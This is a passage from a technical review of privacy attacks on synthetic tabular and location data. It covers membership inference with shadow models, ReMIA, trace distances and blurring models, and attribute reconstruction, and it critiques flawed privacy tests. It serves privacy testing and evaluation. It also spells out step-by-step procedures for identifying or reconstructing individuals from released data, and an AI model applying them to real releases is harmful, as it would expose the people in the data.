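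Gen-LRA needs more computation than the other two, about 27 seconds per release in *Synth-MIA* against half a second for DOMIAS, but this is still trivial. Kernel density estimators work poorly with many columns, which is a bigger limitation. The benchmark tables had at most about 100 columns after encoding, and Ward and colleagues say the method would need rethinking for much wider ones.

### Shadow models

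The attacks so far score a record by the rows around it. Shadow models let the attacker learn directly how the release changes when the target is in the data. The attacker needs to know the publisher's algorithm and have auxiliary data:

1. Draw a large number of tables from the auxiliary data, each as big as the real one. Put the target's record in half of them and a random other record in the rest.
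2. Fit the publisher's algorithm to each table and sample a release from it.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish releases made with the target from releases made without.
4. Apply the classifier to the real release.

Stadler and colleagues brought this method to synthetic tables in the paper subtitled *Anonymisation Groundhog Day*. A release is too large for a simple classifier, so they summarised each one by its column averages, histograms and correlations. In TAPAS, Houssiau and colleagues replaced these general summaries with counts chosen for the target. The attacker picks random sets of columns and, for each set, counts the synthetic rows that match the target on every column. For the Harbour man, one count might be of men from Harbour and another of severe cases over 70 in Harbour.

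If the generator preserves a count, that count is one higher on average when the target is in the data. The difference is easier to detect when the combination of values is rare. A release of 1,000 rows might contain 400 women from North, but random sampling moves that number by about 15 either way, which hides the effect of one more woman. The number of severely ill men over 70 from Harbour might go from one to two, with random variation of about one. A single count is still weak evidence, but the classifier can combine thousands. *Achilles' Heels* (Meeus, Guépin and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 counts and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It also extended the method to numeric columns by counting rows at or below the target's value.

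Testing membership this way takes a lot of computation. Meeus and colleagues fitted 4,000 shadow generators for each target record, which took between 1.5 and 6 hours. Testing everybody in a table of 1,000 people would take up to 250 days of computation, even though their generators were simple and fast.

Testing attacks that use no auxiliary data takes even more computation. The release-only attack by Guépin and colleagues, described above, replaces auxiliary data with data made from the release. An attacker with real auxiliary data can fit 2,000 shadow generators per target once and use the same classifier on any number of releases. With substitute data, the shadow generators are specific to one release, so the tester has to fit 200,000 per target to measure the average accuracy over 100 test releases. A real attacker with a single release would need only 2,000.

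### Which records to attack

Testers have the computing power to train shadow models for only a handful of people, so the choice of people has a large effect on the result. Stadler and colleagues attacked five random records and five hand-picked records with a rare value in one column. Houssiau and colleagues attacked the one record that would be least likely if every column were independent. Both ways of finding unusual records can miss rare combinations of common values. For example, a census table may contain only one 19-year-old widow, but because many people are 19 and many are widowed, she has no rare value and her likelihood under independence is not especially low.

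Meeus and colleagues proposed ranking people by their average distance to their five closest neighbours in the real table:

V(x) = (1/5) · Σ d(x, x_i), summed over the five closest records x_i.

They chose ten records with each method and ran the same attack on all of them. The average AUCs were:

| How the tester chose the records | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Bayesian network | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Bayesian network |
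| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest likelihood | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Distance to neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

On synthetic data that a Bayesian network generated from the UK census, a tester who attacked ten random people would have found an AUC of 0.54 and might have called the release safe. The same attack on the ten most isolated people had an AUC of 0.86. The distances used to rank people by isolation take very little time to compute, and the ranking changed little when Meeus and colleagues used other distance measures or a different number of neighbours.

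Even 0.86 may be too low for some of these people, because the experiment redrew the other rows for every fit. Krčo and colleagues showed that this can hide a person's risk.

Research on other kinds of machine-learning model suggests that deleting the most isolated people's records before release makes the next most isolated people more vulnerable. Meeus and colleagues leave open whether this also happens with synthetic data.

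### Two fits instead of a thousand

*ReMIA* (relative membership inference attack) is meant to give results like those of shadow models with only two fits. The attacker has to say which of two training tables each person was in, whereas in the usual game the attacker has to say whether a person was in the data.

Suppose an organisation has 1,500 records. The tester splits them at random into three groups of 500, A, B and C. They fit the generator to A and C together and sample one release, then fit it to B and C together and sample another. Next, they train a neural network to tell the two releases apart, continuing well past the point of overfitting, until it sorts the synthetic rows with an AUC of 0.99. They then give the network the real records in A and B, which were not in its training data, and check whether it assigns each one to the release whose generator was fitted to that record.

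The network can do this only if each release contains traces of its own training table. General patterns in the population appear in both releases, so they don't help the network tell A from B. If the generator has learned only such patterns, the AUC on the real records should be close to 0.5.

Scassola and colleagues tested the ReMIA score on a fake generator that copied a fixed share p of its rows from the training table and took the rest from unseen records. The best possible AUC of a membership attack on this generator is (1 + p)/2, and the ReMIA score followed it closely. On real generators, ReMIA found a risk in 24 of the 33 combinations of dataset and generator, compared with 22 for DOMIAS and 3 for DCR. ReMIA needed two fits and less than half a minute of further computation, while the shadow-model attack needed 1,200 fits per target.

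ReMIA's scores track attacks on typical records much more closely than shadow-model attacks on outliers. Across generators and datasets, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with those of DOMIAS and 0.64 with those of shadow models attacking a typical record. With shadow models attacking the most isolated record, the correlation was 0.17, and these attacks scored 16 points higher on average (on a scale where chance is 50 and perfect is 100). The paper's claim of "sensitivity comparable to state-of-the-art" attacks is therefore true only for typical people. ReMIA averages over everyone in A and B, so a generator that exposes a few people and protects the rest will get a good score.

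ReMIA also tests the generator rather than the release, because neither of its two synthetic tables is the one the organisation will publish. The three authors work for Aindo, a company that sells one of the 11 generators in the comparison. That generator's ReMIA score on the Adult data was 0.60, close to the 0.63 from the shadow-model attack, so the new score made the company's product look only slightly safer.

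### Linked tables

Many databases spread one person's data over several tables, such as a table of customers and a table of their purchases. Shafieinejad and colleagues' MIDST competition on bank records was the largest test of attacks on this kind of data before 2026. In the tracks on linked tables, teams also received synthetic versions of the bank's other tables, but these did not help. The winning team ignored them and, when it had no access to the model's weights, did slightly worse than on a single table.

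*Finding Connections* (Ward, Wang and Cheng, 2026) argues that attackers should look for people instead of rows. Its attack represents each person as a small graph, with one node for the person and one for each linked row. A neural network trained on the synthetic data compresses each graph into a short list of numbers. The attacker then measures the distance between the target's numbers and those of the closest synthetic person, so the attack is a version of DCR for whole people.

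Their first demonstration uses an invented database where every member has 100 transactions and every non-member has one. Attacks on the customer table do no better than guessing, while the new attack has an AUC of 0.999. This result is weak evidence of a privacy leak, since anyone could separate the two groups by counting transactions, without seeing the release. Das and colleagues criticised other datasets for the same flaw, because their members and non-members differed before any model was involved. The example shows only that the new attack can use information that spans several tables.

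The experiments on real data are more convincing. The members and the holdout were separate sets of people from the same three databases, with 1,000 people in each training set. On Californian census data, the best single-table attack identified no members without false positives. The new attack identified 15% of them when the generator was RelDiff and 7% when it was ClavaDDPM, the model from the MIDST competition. On Airbnb data, it identified only 1%. The single-table attacks used only each person's main record, and the paper did not test them with simple additions such as the number of linked rows, so part of the gap could be due to a weak comparison. Even so, a publisher who releases linked tables but tests attacks on only one of them misses a route that an attacker could use.

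### No attack wins everywhere

*Synth-MIA* compares the attacks that need little compute on the widest range of data, with 48 datasets and nine generators and five runs of each. It ranks ten attacks on every release from 1 (best) to 10, so a middling attack would average 5.5. The table gives the ranks for the attacks described here and for the Data Plagiarism Index (DPI), which takes the records closest to the target and divides the number of synthetic ones by the number of auxiliary ones.

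| Attack | Needs auxiliary data | Seconds per release | Average rank by AUC | Average rank by TPR at 1% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DCR | No | 0.14 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| DCR-Diff | Yes | 0.15 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| DPI | Yes | 0.12 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| DOMIAS | Yes | 0.53 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Gen-LRA | Yes | 27 | 4.0 | 3.8 |

The ranks vary a lot from one release to the next, with standard deviations of around 2.5. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 25% of the releases, more than any other attack, and every attack came first at least once. DOMIAS beat all its competitors in the paper that introduced it, but here it is barely better than average. DPI has the best average rank by AUC, but when the tester allows no false positives its average rank is 6.5, the worst of the ten attacks. This is probably because DPI's score is a ratio of two small counts and can take only a few values, so many records tie for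 the highest score and the attacker cannot single out a few with confidence.

The paper on Gen-LRA reports a similar comparison on 1,525 releases. Gen-LRA had the highest AUC on 39% of them and the next best attack on 16%, so Gen-LRA was still beaten on roughly 60%. The group behind both comparisons also invented Gen-LRA, so an independent comparison would be useful. The choice of attack mattered less on the 100 releases with the highest AUCs, where Gen-LRA averaged 0.589 and plain DCR 0.579. RealTabFormer, a transformer that often produces near copies of its training rows, made 42 of these 100 releases, and any attack can find such copies easily.

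A tester who runs only one attack will therefore often underestimate the leak, so testers usually run many and report the highest result. In *Risk In Context*, Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran all 13 attacks in the library on generators that received only 32 to 128 real rows. They found that generators leaked more when they received fewer rows. For TVAE, the highest AUC fell from 0.67 with 32 rows to 0.59 with 128.

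Reporting the highest of 13 attack results tends to overstate how well attacks work, because each result is partly luck. *Synth-MIA* includes PATEGAN, a differentially private GAN, with ε = 1, which should prevent any attack from identifying more than about 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, apart from a tiny allowance for δ. The benchmark reports an average of 3.8% for the best attack and presents PATEGAN as a private generator that can fail. That may be right, since Stadler and colleagues found such failures in real implementations. But the benchmark used the true membership labels to pick the best attack, and with a small holdout, one or two records can determine how many members an attack seems to identify. To distinguish a broken guarantee from luck, the tester would have to pick the best attack on one set of records and test it on another.

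An attacker can also combine attacks. In the MIDST competition, the runners-up among teams attacking single tables without access to the model's weights fed a classifier with scores from a shadow-model attack, scores from DOMIAS, distances to the synthetic rows and the record's own numerical columns. They identified 22% of members at an FPR of 10%. Teams in the competition also saved computation by using the same 30 shadow models for every record they attacked, instead of fitting thousands for each person. Their results were well above the 10% that guessing would give, but such an attack learns what members look like in general and may miss what is peculiar to one person.

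If the split is fair and the score is too high to be luck, one successful attack is enough to show that the release leaks, even if the other 12 fail. A low score shows only that those particular attacks failed on those particular people. Van Breugel and colleagues likewise warn that their own attack "should not be used as a certificate for data privacy."

It makes sense to start with the fast attacks, which take under a minute in total, and to stop if one clearly succeeds. If they all fail, the next step is to run shadow models for the most isolated people. With a fast generator and a table of 1,000 rows, testing ten such people takes at most about 60 hours. With a neural generator that needs an hour per fit, the 1,200 fits for a single person would take 50 days on one machine, so many testers will have to settle for ReMIA. In that case, the low score applies to typical patients, and isolated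 patients such as the 71-year-old from Harbour remain untested.

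## Testing membership in synthetic location traces

The attacks on tables compare records column by column, for example the Harbour patient's age with a synthetic patient's age. A location trace has no fixed columns. The invented Tuesday described earlier has five stops, and the same man's Wednesday might have nine, at different times and in a different order. The tester therefore has to decide how to measure closeness between traces before looking for the closest synthetic one.

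### Distances between traces

The *Hausdorff distance* treats a trace as a set of points. For every point in either trace, the tester finds the closest point in the other, then keeps the largest of these gaps. The *Fréchet distance* also accounts for the order of the points. If two people walked along the two traces, each free to pause but not to turn back, the Fréchet distance would be the length of the shortest rope that could join them throughout the walk.

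Suppose a woman lives at one end of a 4 km road and works at the other, and a man does the reverse. The Hausdorff distance between their home–work–home traces is zero because both traces contain the same two places. The Fréchet distance is 4 km because the traces start 4 km apart.

Many papers on trace generators instead use the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one list of places into another. Changing "flat, office, mosque, clinic, flat" into "flat, office, café, clinic, flat" takes one substitution in five stops, so the two traces are 80% similar. The distance works for traces of different lengths, but it ignores how far apart places are, so replacing the mosque with a café next door counts the same as replacing it with one across the city.

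Density ratios, which helped with tables, are hard to use for location traces. The generator in *M-STAR* (2025) produces a week of hourly positions on a grid. For Beijing, each trace has 168 columns with 900 possible map cells per column, so no realistic sample of auxiliary traces would be large enough to estimate how common a particular week is.

Roads also make closeness weaker evidence of membership. Cherigui and colleagues point out that road networks and routines confine people to a small part of the traces possible on a map. Two strangers who commute along the same motorway can have very similar traces, so a synthetic trace close to one of them need not come from either. Yet almost everyone's trace is unique in its details. Two or three unusual stops can reveal a person even if their whole trace is no closer to the release than a stranger's, and a single distance over the whole trace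 can easily miss this.

The same details help a tester choose whom to attack. *Measuring Membership Privacy on Aggregate Location Time-Series* (2019) studied attacks on counts of the number of people at each place in each time slot, rather than on synthetic traces. Among travellers on London's public transport, the number of different places a person visited best distinguished the 10% who were easiest to identify from the 10% who were hardest. The easiest to identify also had a unique pattern in about 14 of the week's 168 time slots, compared with 4 for the hardest. Travel in the late evening and at weekends also helped the attacker. It would be sensible to start with people like these when testing synthetic traces.

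### Attacks that use the model's weights

Bouras and colleagues reviewed the papers introducing a range of GANs, VAEs and diffusion models for location traces, and found that none included a membership inference attack. They then attacked four generators themselves, assuming the attacker has the trained model, including its weights.

Two of the four are GANs. If a GAN's opposing network, the *discriminator*, has memorised its training traces, it should be more confident that they are real than it is about real traces it has never seen. With D(x) for the probability it gives to trace x being real, the membership score is

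s(x) = log [D(x) / (1 − D(x))].

The formula turns a probability of 0.9 into 2.2 and one of 0.99 into 4.6, which spreads out the most confident answers. It doesn't change the order of the traces, so it doesn't affect the AUC.

The other two are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The attacker adds some random noise ε to the trace, asks the network to predict that noise, and measures the error. The error should be smaller for traces from the training set. The score is the average error with its sign reversed:

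s(x) = −(1/T) Σ E‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖².

Here x_t is the trace with noise at level t, ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's prediction, E averages over random draws of the noise, and the sum runs over T noise levels. Bouras and colleagues used 50 randomly chosen levels.

| Generator | Type | Data | Members / non-members | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MoveSim | GAN | GeoLife (GPS traces) | 7,000 / 2,500 | 0.700 |
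| LSTM-TrajGAN | GAN | Foursquare (check-ins in New York) | 2,052 / 1,027 | 0.503 |
| DiffTraj | Diffusion | DiDi (taxi trips in Chengdu) | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.501 |
| Diff-RNTraj | Diffusion | DiDi (taxi trips in Chengdu) | 2,000 / 2,000 | 0.495 |

MoveSim's discriminator scored the training trace higher than the held-out trace in 70% of pairs. This is good evidence of memorisation if the held-out traces came from the same kind of people as the training traces. The other three results are indistinguishable from guessing.

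### What an AUC near 0.5 leaves open

The three low scores don't rule out a serious leak for a few people. With 2,052 members and 1,027 non-members, the AUC of an attack whose scores were pure noise would typically be off by about 0.01. The true AUC for LSTM-TrajGAN could therefore be as high as 0.525, the same as in the earlier example of an attack that is certain about five members in 100. Bouras and colleagues don't report the TPR at a low FPR, which would have shown whether a small group stood out.

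The training and holdout groups may also have contained traces from the same people. The Foursquare dataset has 3,079 weekly traces from 193 people, and the two groups together contain exactly 3,079 traces. The original experiments with LSTM-TrajGAN split this dataset by trace. If Bouras and colleagues did the same, the average person had about eleven weeks in the training data and five in the holdout. This overlap could hide a leak, as with the commuter's Monday and Tuesday traces.

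The attack on the GANs is also simple. It uses one number from the discriminator, but the released data come from the generator, which might expose people in ways the discriminator doesn't reflect. The MIDST competition showed that an attack with full access to a model's weights can fail where a better one with the same access succeeds. Bouras and colleagues say that other attacks could find leaks theirs missed. Another group had published such an attack on LSTM-TrajGAN a month earlier, although it looks for a different kind of member.

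### Blurring models have two sets of members

LSTM-TrajGAN is a blurring model. It encodes each stop of a real trace, mixes in random noise and outputs an altered trace with the same timestamps. A phone company might train such a model on last year's traces, then use it to blur this year's traces and publish the output. That output could expose people in this year's traces even if the model has memorised nobody from last year's.

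Cherigui and colleagues designed an attack on the input traces. The attacker has auxiliary traces, the target's own trace, and the generator's design and training settings, but not its weights:

1. Split the auxiliary traces into three groups: one for training, one for blurring and one as a control.
2. Train a copy of the blurring model on the training group.
3. Run the blurring group through the copy to get blurred traces.
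4. Measure the distances from the blurring group to these blurred traces, and from the control group to the same blurred traces.
5. Set the threshold halfway between the two groups' average distances.
6. Find the trace in the real release that is closest to the target's. If its distance is at or below the threshold, answer "member".

Suppose the average distance is 0.4 km for the blurring group and 2 km for the control group. The threshold is then 1.2 km, and a target whose closest blurred trace is 0.5 km away counts as a member.

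The attack compares the target only with released traces that have the same number of visits. This loses little information, because LSTM-TrajGAN preserves the length of each trace. A trace can sometimes be ruled out by its length alone. If a woman made 37 visits in a week and the release contains no trace with 37 visits, her week was not among the inputs.

Cherigui and colleagues tested LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN, a variant that generates traces the same way but has a different discriminator. The attack was right 88.3% of the time for LSTM-TrajGAN on the Foursquare data when it used only the Fréchet distance. The table shows the accuracy with a measure that also includes the other information about each visit, such as the hour and the type of place.

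| Data | Generator | Full knowledge | A quarter of the target's visits | No auxiliary data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foursquare | LSTM-TrajGAN | 98.5% | 81.8% | 98.5% |
| Foursquare | exGAN | 80.0% | 66.0% | 70.0% |
| GeoLife | LSTM-TrajGAN | 94.5% | 79.0% | 95.0% |
| GeoLife | exGAN | 91.5% | 76.5% | 93.3% |

In the last column, the attacker splits the release itself into three groups and trains the copy on blurred traces. This attack did about as well as one with real auxiliary traces, except for exGAN on Foursquare, where the results varied a lot between runs. On tabular data, Guépin and colleagues found that attackers without auxiliary data did much worse. The results probably differ because a blurred trace lies so close to its original that a roughly correct threshold is good enough.

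The experiment reports only accuracy, not the TPR at a low FPR. But if the test used equal numbers of members and non-members, an accuracy of 98.5% means the attack wrongly flagged at most 3% of the non-members. Few attacks on synthetic tables come close to that accuracy.

### How the same model passes one test and fails another

Bouras and colleagues tried to identify the traces used to train LSTM-TrajGAN, and their attack had an AUC of 0.503. Using the same Foursquare dataset, Cherigui and colleagues identified the model's input traces with 98.5% accuracy. The results don't conflict because the two attacks had different targets.

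A procedure that moves every stop 200 metres in a random direction shows how different the two risks can be. It has no training data, so nobody can find a training trace in it. But an attacker who knows a woman's real trace will find a released trace that stays within 200 metres of it all week, and will conclude that she is in the data. Cherigui and colleagues similarly describe the output of LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN as shifted and blurred versions of the original traces. They partly attribute this to the models' tendency to memorise training data, but the attack would work without memorisation.

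Training the model with differential privacy would limit what it reveals about its training traces, but would not protect the input traces, which pass through the model afterwards. Protecting those would require a separate guarantee for the blurring step, with enough noise to hide any one person's input. A publisher who reports an ε for a blurring model should therefore say whether it covers the training traces or the input traces.

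A publisher may also blur the same traces that it used for training. Each person then belongs to both sets, and a test of the training traces alone could find no privacy risk for anyone, even though the release contains a slightly altered copy of each person's trace for the week.

### Trajectory-user linking

The papers that introduced LSTM-TrajGAN and exGAN supported their privacy claims with an older score, *trajectory-user linking*. A classifier learns from labelled traces how each person moves, then tries to identify who made a new trace. If the classifier does much worse on blurred traces than on real ones, the researchers conclude that blurring protects people.

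For LSTM-TrajGAN, the linker matched 94% of real traces and 46% of blurred ones to the right person, but it was trained only on real traces. If a model moved everybody's trace 2 km north, a linker like this would fail completely, even though an attacker who had seen a few shifted traces could undo the shift.

Cherigui and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fairer comparison, blurring the training traces as well. A second linker, trained on these and tested on the blurred traces in the release, identified the right person 76% of the time. Blurring therefore reduced accuracy by 18 percentage points, compared with 48 in the original comparison. An attacker could train such a linker with a few named traces from the people they want to identify and a copy of the blurring model.

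Even the original 46% was weak evidence of privacy. Random guessing among the 193 people would be right about 0.5% of the time, and the linker did roughly 90 times better.

Retraining the linker makes the score more accurate, but it doesn't test membership. The linker chooses from a fixed list of people who are all in the data, so it never determines whether someone is in the data. The score is also meaningless for a generator that starts from pure noise, since none of its traces corresponds to a particular real person. Cherigui and colleagues advise against using the score as a privacy test, even in their corrected version.

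### Classifiers that measure realism

Other researchers report membership inference attacks, but some of these are a different test. In *WorldMove, a global open data for human mobility*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present synthetic traces for more than 1,600 cities in 179 countries. To check for leaks, they trained classifiers to tell real traces in the training set from synthetic ones. The classifiers were right between 50% and 60% of the time, which the researchers interpret as strong privacy protection.

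This test contains no non-members, so it measures how realistic the synthetic traces are. Two extreme cases show why the result says nothing about privacy:

- If a generator copies every training trace exactly, a classifier cannot tell the copies from the originals. It is right 50% of the time, and the release looks perfectly private.
- If a generator scatters stops at random across the map, including lakes and runways, a classifier is right almost 100% of the time. The release looks dangerous, though it contains no information about anybody.

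WorldMove may still be safe for most of the places it covers. Its real traces came from cities in China, Senegal and the United States, so people who live elsewhere are very unlikely to be members. The main concern is for the phone and bank-card users whose records were used in training. Yuan and colleagues have also published the trained model, so an attacker has its weights. Since it is a diffusion model, the noise-prediction attack that Bouras and colleagues used would be a natural test. Yuan and colleagues could run it on the training traces and on traces from people in the same cities whose data were not used in training.

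WorldMove generates its traces with a diffusion model from an earlier paper, *Noise Matters* (2024), which reports attack success below 60% on data from Shanghai and Nanchang. *Noise Matters* describes the classifiers' positive examples as traces from the training data and the negative examples only as traces from outside it. The negative examples could be synthetic traces or held-out real ones, so it is unclear which test the paper ran. *Chain-of-Planned-Behaviour Workflow Elicits Few-Shot Mobility Generation in LLMs* (2024), which presents a generator based on a language model, reports attack success rates between 50.1% and 52.1% and concludes that there is almost no privacy concern.

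Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *All Cities are Equal*, introduce a generator called UniMob and report that no classifier exceeded 65% accuracy, which they interpret as resistance to the attack. They don't specify what the classifiers compared either, but neither possible comparison supports that interpretation. If the classifiers compared real traces with synthetic ones, their accuracy has no bearing on privacy. If they compared members with non-members, 65% is a clear leak. With bell-shaped scores, it corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71, similar to the one that Bouras and colleagues found for MoveSim.

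### Tests with real non-members

The membership test in *M-STAR* includes non-members. For each generated trace, it finds the most similar trace in the training set and the most similar trace in the test set, which the generator never saw. Classifiers then predict which match came from the training set, using features such as the distance between the traces and the gaps between their start and end points. They did so with less than 60% accuracy.

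Two features of the data bias this result in opposite directions. The training set is larger than the test set by five to three, so the best match in it will tend to be closer even if the generator has memorised nothing. This makes the generator seem to leak more than it does. In the Beijing data, 100,000 people contributed about 291,000 weekly traces. If the random split was by trace, many people had one week in training and another in the test set, which would hide a leak. The Shenzhen data contain one trace per person, so they avoid the second problem.

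Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), whose lead author also led UniMob, tested a newer system, MOTION, more carefully in *Beyond Trajectory Statistics*. MOTION uses language models to plan people's movements, guided by patterns from real histories. The researchers attacked 134 members and 134 non-members, using different people to train and test the attack. The attacker had no access to the training records, the model or its prompts, and used four features based on Levenshtein distance. Accuracy was modestly above 50%, and the paper concludes only that it found no evidence of severe exposure under this attack.

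That is a fair conclusion, but the test is small. With 268 people, an attacker who guesses at random will often score 47% or 53%. A false positive rate of 1% would allow only one of 134 people to be wrongly flagged, so the test gives little information about the few people who are easiest to recognise.

Wu, Qin and Ma (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Trip Data Generation in Public Transport*, train a random forest to tell real training trips from real holdout trips, then apply it to the synthetic trips and report the average probability of membership. A random forest tends to recognise records from its own training set, so the average would probably be high if every synthetic trip were a copy of a training trip. But if only 1% of the synthetic trips were copies, the average would rise by less than one percentage point, even though the people who made those trips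 would be completely exposed.

### Similarity to the training traces

Papers on trace generators often include a *uniqueness test*, which finds the training trace most similar to each generated one. In *Noise Matters*, more than 90% of the generated traces shared at most 40% of their locations with any single training trace. *M-STAR* reports similarities mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, with none equal to 1, and *UniMob* reports similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.8. All three papers take these results as a sign that the generator doesn't copy.

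The figures rule out complete copies among the traces that the researchers checked, but not partial ones. In a week of 168 hourly positions, a similarity of 0.8 means about 134 positions match. Most of these could be nights at home and days at the office, which thousands of people in the same two map cells would share. Or they could include a Thursday evening at a clinic that only one person in the training data visited.

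A holdout can help distinguish these cases, which similarity alone cannot do. The tester can run the same search on an equally large set of traces from people who were not in the training data. If the generated traces are just as similar to those, the similarity comes from routines that many people share. If they are clearly more similar to the training traces, the generator has copied something from them.

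## Reconstructing hidden attributes and locations

Membership attacks start from a person's whole record, which few outsiders could obtain. Reconstruction is often the more realistic threat because it needs only a few facts. For the 71-year-old man from Harbour, these are his age, sex and district, which his neighbours already know.

### Filling in a table

The usual attack on a table treats the release as training data:

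1. Pick a hidden column, such as the stage of the disease.
2. Train a predictor on the synthetic rows, with the known columns (age, sex and district) as inputs and the hidden column as the answer.
3. Give the predictor the target's real age, sex and district, and record its answer.
4. Repeat for every other hidden column.

If most synthetic men of about 70 from Harbour have severe disease, the predictor will output "severe". The attacker needs no auxiliary data and no knowledge of the generator. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) point out in *Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* that medical researchers fill gaps in their data in the same way, so any improvement in gap-filling software also improves the attack.

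Plain accuracy is a poor way to grade these guesses. Suppose that 90 of the clinic's 100 patients have mild disease and 10 have severe disease. An attacker who answers "mild" every time is right about 90% of them and has learned nothing. Golob and colleagues therefore give each correct answer a weight of n/count(v), where n is the number of training records and count(v) is the number that have the correct value v:

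score = 100 × (total weight of the correct answers) / (total weight of all answers).

Here a mild patient has a weight of 100/90, or about 1.1, and a severe patient has a weight of 10. The table compares the attacker who always says "mild" with one who uses a predictor:

| Attacker | Mild patients right | Severe patients right | Plain accuracy | Weighted score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always says "mild" | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 50% |
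| Uses a predictor | 81 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 87% | 75% |

The predictor has lower plain accuracy than always guessing the most common value, but it finds six of the ten people with the sensitive value. The weighted score is the average of the success rates for each value, so in a column with C different values, always guessing the most common one scores 100/C, however uneven the distribution.

Scores from different tables are hard to compare because guessing the most common value works better on some tables than others. It scores 10.5% on average over the hidden columns of the Adult census data, but 42.5% on a US diabetes survey in which most columns are yes-or-no questions. A score of 45% would be alarming on Adult but only 2.5 percentage points better than guessing on the survey.

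The score also doesn't suit numeric columns. A guess of $49,900 for an income of $50,000 counts as wrong, and if every income is different, each one is a rare value. Golob and colleagues measured the size of the error instead for a table of Californian housing data.

### Fourteen attacks on thirteen generators

Golob and colleagues ran 14 attacks against 13 methods of producing a data release, using five datasets. Eight of the attacks train a standard predictor for each hidden column. The other six are new and predict the hidden columns jointly. Two of the 13 methods, cell suppression and rank swapping, don't generate synthetic data. Cell suppression deletes the rows of people whose known attributes are too rare and publishes the other rows unchanged, while rank swapping exchanges values between rows.

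The main experiment used 10,000 rows of the Adult dataset. The attacker knew six attributes (age, sex, race, country of birth, education and marital status) and guessed the other nine. The table gives weighted scores for selected releases. MST is a marginal-based generator with differential privacy.

| Release | Commonest value | Logistic regression | Random forest | Best single attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
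| Cell suppression | 10.5 | 17.3 | 52.3 | 55.7 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion) | 10.5 | 16.9 | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop (decision trees) | 10.5 | 16.7 | 28.8 | 31.1 |
| TVAE | 10.5 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 10.3 | 15.7 | 25.4 | 27.0 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 16.0 | 16.2 |

They conclude that the choice of generator matters far more than the choice of attack. The random forest's score ranges from 16.0 to 38.9 across the synthetic releases, but the strongest attacks score within a few points of each other on any one release.

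However, this holds only for competent attacks. Logistic regression scores between 12% and 18% on every release, including the table of real rows left after cell suppression. A tester who ran only logistic regression would have concluded that all these methods were about equally safe. Once a tester has a good random forest, the remaining time is better spent comparing generators than refining the attack.

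CoBP-RA, the best attack on average, starts with a random forest's guesses and then adjusts them using links between the hidden columns. Suppose the clinic's table also listed each patient's drug, and the random forest predicted the target's drug with high confidence but gave several stages similar probabilities. The attacker would find the synthetic patients most like the target, count how often each drug occurs with each stage among them, and use the counts to adjust the guess about the stage. Averaged over all the releases, this adjustment raised the score only from 26.5 to 28.2.

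Two further experiments suggest that the release itself limits how well attacks can reconstruct hidden attributes. Choosing the best attack for each record with hindsight would add more than 11 points, but nothing in the known attributes indicates which attack to trust. Golob and colleagues also tried predicting the hidden columns one after another, using each prediction to help make the next. Even when they supplied the true earlier values, a random forest gained only four points on the TabDDPM release.

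### What the attacker knows, and who is exposed

The score also depends on how many attributes the tester gives the attacker, and which ones. On Adult, a random forest scored about 12% with three known attributes, 28% with six and 31% with ten. With six facts about behaviour, such as employment and working hours, it scored 27.8%, compared with 24.2% for six demographic facts. In the diabetes survey, demographic facts revealed more. A tester can't know what a real attacker will know, so it makes sense to try several sets of known attributes and report the worst result.

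An average over the hidden columns can also mislead. On the TabDDPM release, the random forest scored 90% on Adult's hidden years-of-education column. This overstates the leak, because the attacker already knew the person's level of education and the hidden column only expresses it as a number. On income, which is far more sensitive, the random forest scored 77.9%, against 50% for guessing. A tester should drop columns that merely repeat a known attribute and report the sensitive ones separately.

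Larger tables are safer with some methods and riskier with others. When the diabetes table grew from 1,000 to 100,000 rows, the random forest's score against TabDDPM fell from 75.1% to 47.7%, because each person had less influence on the model. Its score against cell suppression rose from 58.6% to 87.1%. In a larger table fewer people have a rare combination of attributes, so the method deletes fewer rows and publishes more real ones.

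Releases with the same average reconstruction score can also expose very different people. Golob and colleagues compared the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes with everybody else. Attackers reconstructed the unusual people's hidden attributes 3.4 times as well as everyone else's from TabDDPM's release, but no better from Synthpop's. Cell suppression protected the smallest minorities by deleting most of their records, but exposed larger groups whose records it kept.

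A high attack score alone doesn't show whether the generator has memorised people or learned about the population. To tell which, evaluators need the memorisation gap, which is the difference between the attack's success on members and on holdout records.

### Three tasks called reconstruction

With location data, researchers use the word "reconstruction" for three different tasks:

| Task | The attacker starts with | The attacker wants |
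| --- | --- | --- |
| Undoing noise | An altered copy of one person's trace | The original trace |
| Recovering traces from counts | The number of people at each place in each time slot | Everybody's individual traces |
| Completing a partly known trace | A release and a few of the target's stops | The target's other stops |

Most published results concern the first two rows of the table. For a release of fully synthetic traces, the relevant task is completing a partly known trace.

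### Undoing noise

Some publishers protect a trace by adding random noise to every stop. The noisy traces often look impossible, with taxis zigzagging across rivers and ships sailing over land. *Reconstruction Attack on Differential Private Trajectory Protection Mechanisms* (Buchholz, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack called RAoPT that exploits this. The attacker adds the same kind of noise to some real traces and trains a neural network to recover the originals, then runs the publisher's noisy traces through the network.

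Their measure compares two distances:

cut = 1 − d(original, reconstruction) / d(original, protected).

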